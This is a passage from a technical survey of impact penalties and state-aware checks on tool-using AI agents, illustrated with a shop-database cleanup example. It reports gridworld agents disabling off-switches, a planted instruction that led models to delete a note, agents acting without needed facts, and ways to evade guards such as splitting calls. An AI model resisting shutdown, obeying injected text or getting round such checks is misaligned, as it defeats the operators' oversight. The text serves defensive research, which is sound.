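One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with an agent that has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box right leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it in a corner. The agent can't restore the exact starting position in either case, so both moves received the full penalty and the agent took the shorter route, which wedged the box.

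Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state:

d(s', b) = (1/N) × Σ over states x of max(ρ(b, x) − ρ(s', x), 0)

N is the number of states, and ρ(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. This value is 1 if the agent is already at x, smaller if x takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent cannot reach x. In a simpler version, ρ is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach.

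Suppose we describe the shop by whether its live orders exist and whether its scratch table exists, which gives four states. Before the agent acts, all four are reachable. They all remain reachable after A, because the script rebuilds the scratch table, so the simpler version gives A a penalty of 0. After B, the two states with live orders are unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

With this measure, the agent pushed the box to the right. But the measure weights all states equally, so losing a trivial record can count as much as losing an important one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could supply the weights. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical beyond small grids because it covers every pair of states.

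### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues observe that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Broken factory equipment, for instance, hampers production of every kind of widget. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore probably also preserve what its designers want, even if they described it badly.

In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not actually pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could earn by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing, written ∅:

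penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the total value under inaction stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer scored the goals.

Suppose the shop chooses serving customers, running tests and preparing accounts as auxiliary goals, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing.

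| Action | Serving customers | Running tests | Preparing accounts | Total change | Divided by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 0.70 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.67 |

A gets a small penalty because testers must wait for the nightly rebuild. B and D get the same penalty though their wording differs, and C's penalty is more than twenty times A's although their texts are identical. The distance between two actions' effects also distinguishes A from C, but the AUP penalty can be computed for a single call by comparing it with doing nothing.

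If the agent earns 0.5 for any call that looks like a completed cleanup, and λ is 1, A is worth 0.47, B and D are each worth −0.17, and C is worth −0.20. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent runs A and refuses the others. Any λ between 0.75 and 15 gives the same decisions.

That range is wide because the numbers are convenient. Usually, nobody knows the right weight beforehand. One can start with a very large weight, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

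AUP penalizes increases in the auxiliary values as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch raises the value of nearly every goal compared with doing nothing. If AUP penalized only decreases, the agent could resist correction without being penalized for those increases.

### Experiments in small grids

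Turner and colleagues compared these design choices in five gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
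| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate test. The comparison is better evidence about baselines than about whether AUP improves on relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on increases. The version of AUP that passed every test had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

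### SafeLife

These grids had at most dozens of states and one planned side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for the green patterns nearby, which are fragile and easily destroyed by a careless agent. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create new living cells at random.

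To score side effects, SafeLife runs each level with and without the agent and compares where the green cells end up. Because chance can affect both, it averages 1,000 later states from each run. The score is the Kantorovich distance between the two average patterns, so moving a cell slightly counts for less than destroying it.

Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing every cell that differed from its starting state. This reduced damage in static levels, but the agents were still far from safe, and larger penalties made them stop working. In levels with spawners, the penalty grew regardless of what the agent did. Such an agent would destroy the spawners if it could, to stop anything from changing, much like the agent that took away the customer's sushi.

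In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard training method, used without any penalty.

| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
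|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that even such an arbitrary goal helped because destroying patterns lowers the value of a wide range of goals, so a drop in the value of almost any one of them gives some warning. However, the simple penalty on changed cells led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, though also to lower reward. AUP was also sensitive to its penalty weight, λ. At five times the default λ, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

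The agents practised for at least five million steps, the first 100,000 of them random, and could do damage throughout. A shop can't let an agent delete its database tables to learn their value, so it would have to train the agent on a copy or estimate the values some other way.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

Inaction is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that, under this baseline, a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Inaction is also a poor baseline for an agent halfway through moving orders between two tables, because stopping there could leave the application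 unable to find half of them.

The usual reply is to replace inaction with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road or finishing the move. But someone has to design that policy for each task, which Lindner and colleagues consider an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise baseline can penalize the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. The starting inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but also to undo its finished work.

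One proposed remedy keeps the inaction baseline and continues rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a large enough reward could also outweigh new side effects, that some tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of a finished task, which the agent should leave alone, from changes it made along the way, which it may undo.

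Some environments are so sensitive that every action leads to a very different future from inaction. A heavy penalty on this difference makes an agent do nothing, while a light one may let it do real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of different futures with and without the action, which would help because random disturbances would affect both sets of probabilities. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that compared probabilities this way, although SafeLife's scoring already compared distributions of states.

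### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that people will switch off in two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

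A command that schedules the deletion of orders_prod for midnight has the same feature. Right after the command runs, an agent that wanted to serve customers could still cancel the deletion, so none of the auxiliary values falls much.

The remedy is to compare two forecasts, one in which the agent makes the call and then does nothing more, and one in which it never makes the call. If the forecasts run past midnight, the scheduled deletion gets the same penalty as B. But Lindner and colleagues note that assuming the agent does nothing more also ignores its sensible plans. The forecast leaves out the landing an agent has planned after a jump, and it treats a call that briefly takes a table offline as a permanent outage. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead, which would mean trusting the agent to carry out the rest of its plan.

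Deleting a backup causes a different problem. If nothing else goes wrong, the shop can serve customers and prepare accounts just as well without the backup, so the penalty is zero. If the model includes a 1% chance that the disk fails, each goal loses 0.1 and the penalty is 0.2/30, or less than 0.01. That is a fair estimate of the average effect on those goals, but smaller than the penalty for A.

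### Goals that miss the damage

If running tests were the shop's only auxiliary goal, A and C would each get a penalty of 1/10 and B and D would get none. The agent would then be more reluctant to delete a scratch table than the shop's orders. Random goals worked in the gridworlds because anything that blocked the agent or trapped an object affected many of those goals. It isn't clear that random goals defined on a company's database would have much to do with its customers.

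Turner and colleagues propose using a few goals related to the agent's work. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could keep those as auxiliary goals when it moved to a more ambitious task. This takes less work than listing every possible accident, but it still misses some harms. In the worked example, sending the customer list to a stranger would incur no penalty because it doesn't affect the agent's ability to achieve any of the three goals.

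### Large changes that people want

Some tasks require a large, permanent change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They weigh the penalty against the task reward, so a large reward for the omelette justifies breaking the eggs, but saving a few steps does not justify breaking a vase.

This depends on setting the reward to the right size. If the shop has closed and its owner wants the records gone, serving customers is worth 0 whatever the agent does, but B still reduces the value of preparing accounts from 10 to 0. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 10/20, or 0.50, for doing what the owner asked.

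Repairs can get even larger penalties. After B, the three goals are worth 0, 10 and 0. A command that recovers the lost orders raises them to 10, 10 and 10, a change of 20. Dividing by the current total of 10 gives a penalty of 2.00, three times the penalty for destroying the orders. If only decreases counted, the penalty would be zero, but in the gridworlds the agent with that version of the penalty disabled its off-switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares each action with stepwise inaction and penalizes only negative effects.

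Small changes can be harmful, too. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because a heavier penalty only makes the AI shut down the plant. Many of the unauthorized writes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* made the right kind of change to the wrong object. Replying to the wrong email, for example, changes about as much as replying to the right one.

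The auxiliary goals could include people's views on which changes are good. But as Lindner and colleagues observe, the designer would then have to specify those views for every situation, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

### States the agent cannot see

The penalties in the worked example are for an agent that knows what orders_test contains. An agent that assumes the table is a scratch copy would calculate the same penalty, 0.03, for C as for A.

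*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that existing impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds because they need to observe the state. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and proposes instead regulating how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. A sequence of actions would count as low-risk if it is sufficiently similar to one that experience has shown to be very safe. This avoids describing the whole world, but it assumes that single actions are harmless in normal states. The proposal would not help with C, which is a single familiar action in an abnormal state.

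Another reply is to calculate the penalty from what the agent believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of AUP that does this, as one of five objectives with a strict order of priority. Another of the five is to preserve people's ability to switch the agent off, so protecting that ability does not depend on the impact penalty alone. But the penalty can still be too small when the agent doesn't know an important fact. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that orders_test holds live orders, the expected changes in the three goals are 0.1, 1 and 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.04, barely more than for A.

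### Recent uses with tool-using agents

Recent work applies the same comparison to individual tool calls. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formal definition of a side effect for agents whose actions someone insures. A contract lists the external parts of the state that matter, such as databases, payments and messages. An action a has a side effect if, for at least one of them,

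P(next external state | a) ≠ P(next external state | no action)

and the agent can't undo the change alone within agreed limits of time and cost.

Chen then prices the action against a "safe default", which the contract fixes in advance so that the operator can't choose a flattering comparison later. For dropping a table, the default is to log the proposed change without running it. The price is

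ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. If ρ is simply the expected loss, and losing the live orders costs $500,000 as before, a 1% chance that orders_test holds them adds $5,000 to the price of dropping it, which is a much clearer warning than an AUP penalty of 0.04. The price measures harm instead of size, but someone has to supply the losses and their probabilities.

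An agent might also do a lot of damage through many small calls, each with a low charge. Armstrong and Levinstein raised a similar worry about several low-impact AIs whose combined impact is large. Chen proposes charging for each call's increase to a running total. Suppose the total charge is the square of the number of rows deleted, in millions. The charge for deleting two million rows at once is 4. If they are deleted in two equal batches, the charges are 1 and then 3, so splitting the job doesn't reduce the total. This works only if the contract counts both batches towards the same total, and an operator might use a second account to keep them separate.

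*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replaces the value functions with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller language models. It also adjusts the weight λ during use to keep the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, raising λ after a harmful action and lowering it slightly after a safe one.

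Other researchers ask only whether an agent can undo a call. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into reversibility classes that developers declare in a registry. A yes-or-no test has the weakness that Krakovna and colleagues found with the box, since it gives the same answer for permanently deleting one order as for permanently deleting two million. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore also considers the cost of undoing an action, and proposes that an agent consult a person if it can't be sure of reversing the action within an acceptable budget.

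*POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It identifies later calls that might reverse a proposed one and, as *Can You Undo It?* reports, rejects the proposal if its reversibility falls below a threshold. POLAR checks the proposed calls against its information about the current state, but doesn't simulate the complete state that would follow. If that information doesn't show that the nightly rebuild is off, A and C will look equally reversible.

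## Checks that read the state of the environment

Before a risky call runs, a state-aware check looks up facts such as whether the nightly rebuild is running and bases its decision on them. It can therefore treat A and C differently even though their texts are identical.

### From the call to a decision

The check has five steps:

1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the proposed call.
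2. The check resolves each name in the call to an actual object. In PostgreSQL, for instance, `orders_test` means the first table of that name along a configurable search path, on whichever server the connection uses.
3. It queries facts about that object, such as who has used it recently.
4. It tests those facts against written preconditions.
5. It allows the call, denies it or asks a person.

The facts a check uses must come from a source the agent can't alter. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that never accepts text in a tool's output as evidence. If an attacker plants a note claiming the customer has agreed to a payment, the check still looks for the customer's actual confirmation.

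For commands that delete data, the shop might use the rule

allow if S and ((U and R) or P)

where the letters stand for four conditions:

- S: the connection leads to the server and database that the task concerns.
- U: no live application has read or changed the table in the past seven days.
- R: within the past 24 hours, a test has restored the table from a backup or a script has rebuilt it.
- P: the owner has approved this exact command, and the table hasn't changed since.

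If S is false, the check denies the call. If S is true but the rest of the rule fails, it asks the owner.

| Fact | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right server and database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rows the command would remove | 200 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Last use by a live application | Never | Seconds ago | Two minutes ago | Seconds ago |
| Last tested backup or rebuild | Last night | None | Five weeks ago | None |
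| Owner's approval | None | None | None | None |
| Decision | Allow | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Checking whether the application has recently used `orders_test` catches C. Checking the date of the last rebuild also catches it here, but only because the developer switched the rebuild off. If the rebuild script had still been running, R would have been true, even though the script restores test rows and not customers' orders.

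The rule doesn't use the number of rows, since a harmless scratch table can be large, but the number helps the person who has to decide. They can make a much better decision from "This deletes 4,000 rows, and the web shop used the table two minutes ago" than from "Allow `DROP TABLE orders_test`?" If the shop has closed and the owner approves B, condition P allows it.

Some of these facts take preparation to collect. PostgreSQL counts the reads and changes for each table but doesn't separate them by account, so the shop would need a log showing which program ran each query. A seven-day window would also miss a report that the accountant runs once a month.

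### Labels on tools

Simpler checks use less information, and the simplest use only a label on the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four such labels, which a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls hints:

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive? | Yes |
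| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The destructive hint can't distinguish A from B. Even if the shop replaced its general SQL tool with a dedicated tool for dropping tables, the hint would apply to the tool as a whole, whichever table name was passed as an argument. A host (the application that runs the agent) that asks for approval before every use of a destructive tool would ask about A every night, and the person answering would soon get used to saying yes.

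The hints are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so under the protocol, hosts should not trust hints from unknown servers. Many servers supply no hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no safety annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the labels were widely used there but too coarse to show, for example, whether a call can be undone.

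Most hosts ignore the destructive hint. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host either asked for approval before calls regardless or never asked. Thirty-two had no approval step by default. An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server's side either.

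Requiring human approval more often would close most of this gap, but it would also add unnecessary requests. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs required no approval by default. If every application required approval before using any tool not labeled as safe, that figure would fall to 5.4%. But among pairs involving tools that had looked destructive and turned out to be harmless, the share requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

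Some servers instead require an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set itself. Yao and colleagues had the agent read a list of notes in which they had planted an instruction to delete a second note. The planted text did not mention the argument, but models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

The group working on the protocol's annotations is considering whether servers should evaluate some annotations at runtime. A server could then label the same tool differently for A and C, but it would have to query the state first, so the label would be the result of a state-aware check.

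### Rules on arguments and history

A rule on arguments can separate A from B, for example by allowing the agent to drop only tables whose names end in "_test". *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards at this level of detail. Every violation in its test set uses a permitted tool, for example to make a transfer that exceeds a limit, so a guard has to examine the amount, the resource or the conditions.

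The source of a tool call's argument can matter as much as its value. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and an attacker's message gives a different account. Both payments would use the same tool and amount, but ToolFence allows only the account from the bill. On the AgentDojo test with Qwen3-max, it reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points.

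Writing such rules for every tool is tedious. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generates them from logs of harmless runs and groups semantically related inputs, so nobody has to list every permitted value. For a travel agent, it might produce a rule that accepts any city. For the shop, grouping by meaning could bring back the original problem. If the logs contain `orders_test` and `returns_test`, a rule that accepts "tables about orders" also accepts `orders_prod`.

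Rules on live state are the first that can catch C. Rules on history also check what has happened, such as whether the agent looked at a record before changing it or has already used up an approval. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that a guard without access to the conversation can't check whether an agent followed a required process. A guard that reads the whole conversation may still lose track of the agent's place in a longer procedure, which *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses by recording which steps remain.

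### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard, published in November 2026, combines all of these kinds of rule. Its rules are written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. For each proposed call, the system forms a context c from the call, facts about the current state and the history of earlier calls. It then applies three kinds of rule. A permit says that an action belongs to an authorized class, a requirement states something that must also be true, and a forbid rules an action out. The admission rule is

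allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) or p₂(c) or …) and (r₁(c) and r₂(c) and …) and not (f₁(c) or f₂(c) or …) and no errors

where the p's are the permits that apply, the r's the requirements and the f's the forbids. At least one permit must hold, so the system denies anything that no rule mentions. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement.

Under the "no errors" condition, LeanGuard denies the call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed. Suppose the call requires that no live application has used the table this week, but the usage log fails to load. A program without this condition might find no entries and treat the table as unused.

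The history rules can require that a condition was true at the previous relevant event, has been true at least once, or has stayed true since some event. The shop could use the third form to require that a table has not changed since its last tested backup.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when it satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. Lean checks the proof when they build the policy, so individual calls need no proof. The theorem doesn't show that the rules are sensible or the facts accurate, and it applies only to calls that pass through the check.

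### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

The main test used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that simulates customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Sankar and colleagues wrote 583 lines of Lean containing 45 rules that cover the agents' 43 tools. In the shop, for example, the customer must own the order, the agent must have read the order's status before changing it, and only a delivered order can be returned.

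Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks without a guard, with LeanGuard, and with a version of it that also told the agent which rule it had broken and how it might comply. Together, the two guarded versions stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of technical faults. Sankar and colleagues sort the violations into five kinds, and one call can belong to several.

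| Kind of violation | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Calling a tool that belongs to the customer's phone | 551 |
| State incompatibility | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Authorization failure | Changing another customer's order | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |

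Sankar and colleagues replayed the unguarded runs through the same rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. Of these, 14 broke a rule about state, 17 a rule about order and 3 a prohibition, with one call counted twice. The true number is probably higher, because the replay couldn't establish whether customers had consented.

No forbidden call ran with LeanGuard, but this follows from the design, because the same rules determine which calls may run and which count as violations. As a more independent measure, a language model judged whether each run broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs, 5.6% of runs with LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs with feedback, although the judge was one of the tested models and made mistakes.

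Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% with LeanGuard, and to 70.9% with LeanGuard plus feedback. Only the drop to 68.9% is statistically significant. Over 1,390 runs, it amounts to about 53 fewer completed tasks, whereas the 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 runs. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful the prevented calls are. A shop would give up many routine tasks to prevent one call like B, but perhaps not to stop an agent from reading a record too late.

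Feedback helped agents recover from denials. With feedback, they met the missing requirement and completed a denied action 48 times, compared with 34 times after a plain refusal. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a permitted version of each denied call, such as a refund to the original payment method. Of 252 denials caused by an argument's value, the search found a provably permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran this search afterwards, so the agents couldn't use the results.

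### The read-only deployment

The effect on harmless tasks was very different in a second test, on a collection of attacks called DTap, where success on those tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents in this deployment had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but nobody had given them permission to change anything, so they couldn't book a trip, place a trade or write a case note when asked.

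The failures confirm this explanation. In 1,918 cases, an agent completed a harmless task without the guard but failed with it. In 992 of these, the guard first blocked the agent from registering a medical patient, and in 810 it first blocked some other change made without permission. Another 103 failed because LeanGuard lacked information or couldn't determine a call's effect, and the remaining 13 differed by chance. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely require changes, agents succeeded 75.1% of the time without the guard and 75.3% with it.

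The same restriction makes the results against attacks look better than they would in ordinary use. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it, but an agent that can't change anything is hard to misuse. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent told the user, such as a false diagnosis or an incorrect bill.

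### Leaving the facts to the agent

Instead of writing queries, a shop could tell the agent to investigate before it acts. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Its 656 cases include refunds, changes to records and control of household devices. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent must find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. Reading the same amount on a different charge doesn't meet these requirements.

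The evaluation covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two software set-ups. In cases that called for one action, 37.0% to 66.9% of attempts to act came before the agent had all the required facts. Once agents had those facts, they acted correctly 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and software.

These models were much better at judging an action than at investigating one. Three of the set-ups were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to say whether a given action should go ahead. On the same cases, they succeeded in at most 52% of runs when they had to collect the facts and act themselves. These figures measure unsupported actions rather than damage, because an action taken too early may still turn out well. For example, an agent in the shop that drops `orders_test` without looking would be right every time it meets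 A.

In another experiment, the researchers removed a decisive record from 43 cases. The three set-ups they tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs, and a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, agents became more cautious when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record. Two set-ups then acted in 6 of the 43 cases each and the third in 10, compared with 20 to 23 without the assurance. The claim may have drawn attention to the missing record.

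A second model that watches the agent may miss the same facts. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, June 2026) took computer tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the environment but not the instructions. In one task, a user wants to clear YouTube from the browser history, and the altered history includes pages from other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. In another, the agent must copy a file into three folders, one of which already holds a different file with that name.

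The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished all 45 altered tasks, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it also did something unsafe. With a guard based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that number fell to 15 (33.3%). The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another. Safe completions stayed at 28 because the guard also stopped one run that would have been safe.

This guard performed best on a separate set of 324 actions, where it correctly classified 79.9% as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. On the 58 actions drawn from altered tasks, it was right only half the time, and no guard scored above 0.48 on macro-F1. The test is small, and newer models might do better. But the guard received only a screenshot and a structured description of the screen. A file the agent is about to overwrite may not appear in either, while a program can find it with a single query.

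### What a check can miss

A state-aware check enforces only the rules that someone wrote. LeanGuard's rules cover the parts of each policy that a program can test at the moment of a call. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 guarded runs that the judge had flagged despite feedback, and found that some involved requirements with no corresponding rule, such as not handing a customer over to a human too early. If the shop's accountant is keeping a few corrected invoices in `orders_test` until Friday, the check will classify the table as unused unless that use appears in the application log.

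The recorded facts may also be wrong. A backup tool might report success because a file exists, even if nothing can be restored from it. In Yao and colleagues' calculation, the 5.4% of pairs that would remain without approval involve destructive tools self-declared as read-only or non-destructive. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and in a few runs it recorded an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

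Shell commands are harder still, because one command can start any program. When LeanGuard can't determine everything a call would change, it denies the call. It denied 5,792 calls on DTap for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands and 835 orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, where the cost wasn't known in advance. In the shop, `psql -f cleanup.sql` runs whatever SQL the file contains. A check could read the file first, but the file might call a second script or build its commands as it runs. Giving the agent a few narrow tools instead of a shell avoids much of the problem.

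### Changes between the check and the call

The result of a live check, like that of a test on a copy, can go out of date before the call runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

LeanGuard reduces the risk by giving each snapshot of the state a revision, a short code computed from the facts the decision depends on. A customer's confirmation is valid only once, for one action and one revision. If the order changes after the customer agrees, the agent has to ask again.

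A database can close the gap between the check and the action for facts about its own tables. In PostgreSQL, the check can open a transaction, lock `orders_test`, test the conditions, drop the table and commit. No other program can write to the table while it is locked. If the application tries to store an order then, the write waits and fails with an error, so the shop at least learns about the problem. But the lock doesn't cover the backup log or an approval stored in another system, and few outside services offer anything like it.

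A check can also miss the combined effect of calls made at the same time. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. A check that compared each price with the unspent budget would approve both, although they total €1,600. The agent can cancel the hotel afterwards, but the flight is non-refundable.

The usual remedy is to reserve the money or the permission before the call runs. LeanGuard records each admitted call in advance, so it counts toward the next decision. If the reply is lost and the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the agent can't simply try again. This works when every call goes through the same check, but it can't account for a colleague who books a taxi from the same budget on another system.

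### Narrow credentials

Some harmful calls don't need a check, because the shop can make them impossible. The database enforces the limits of the agent's credential whatever the agent writes. If the agent's account owns `orders_test` but has no rights over `orders_prod`, B and D both fail with a permission error, and so does any other wording of the same deletion.

The limits have to match the task. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, observe that an agent with a person's credential can reach everything that person can. In their system, the data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow them. The system can also restrict a query before it runs and remove confidential fields from the result. LeanGuard's permissions for DTap are narrower still. Each specifies one resource,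 one operation, a maximum amount and a period of validity, with no wildcards.

This arrangement doesn't prevent C, because the agent needs permission to drop `orders_test` for its nightly work. The shop can prevent C by denying the live application's account permission to write to test tables. The developer's change then fails at the first order, and no live orders accumulate in them. This takes one line of configuration and doesn't require judging any particular call.

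Credentials fail as a safeguard when they allow more than their owners think, like the token in the PocketOS deletion, or when the agent can get a stronger one, like the superuser's password in Kaya and colleagues' trials. Even a narrow credential doesn't stop an agent from misusing the rights it has. An agent whose account can issue refunds of up to $50 could repeatedly refund the wrong customer, so the shop would still need a check that looks up who paid.

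## The methods compared on matched pairs of calls

Credentials rule out some calls, but the shop still needs a check for the rest. It also needs to test whether that check responds to consequences or only to wording. Ordinary logs are poor evidence for this because wording and effect usually go together in them, so the test uses matched pairs of calls, which separate the two.

### Building the pairs

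The design crosses wording with effect, as Frias did for written instructions, and adds pairs with the same text but different states.

| Wording | Effect | Database or file pair | Email or payment pair | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | `DROP TABLE orders_test` and `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS orders_test`, on the scratch copy | Emails to one customer that begin "Hi Ana" and "Hello Ana" | Verdicts that change with trivial edits |
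| Similar | Different | A and B | Refunds of $50 and $5,000 for a $50 order | Approval of a harmful call that resembles a harmless one |
| Different | Similar | B and D | A payment written as a structured call and as a line of Python | Missed harm, or false alarms, caused by unfamiliar wording |
| Different | Different | Counting the rows in orders_prod and deleting a backup folder | Reading an invoice and changing the supplier's bank details | Only gross errors, since the wording gives the answer away |
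| Identical | Different | A and C | "Pay invoice 88", before and after a colleague has paid it | Ignoring the state |

A test should score checks on pairs rather than single calls. On pairs like A and C, a check that allows everything gets half the calls right, but never both calls in a pair. A check that sees only the text and allows it at random with probability p gets both calls right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

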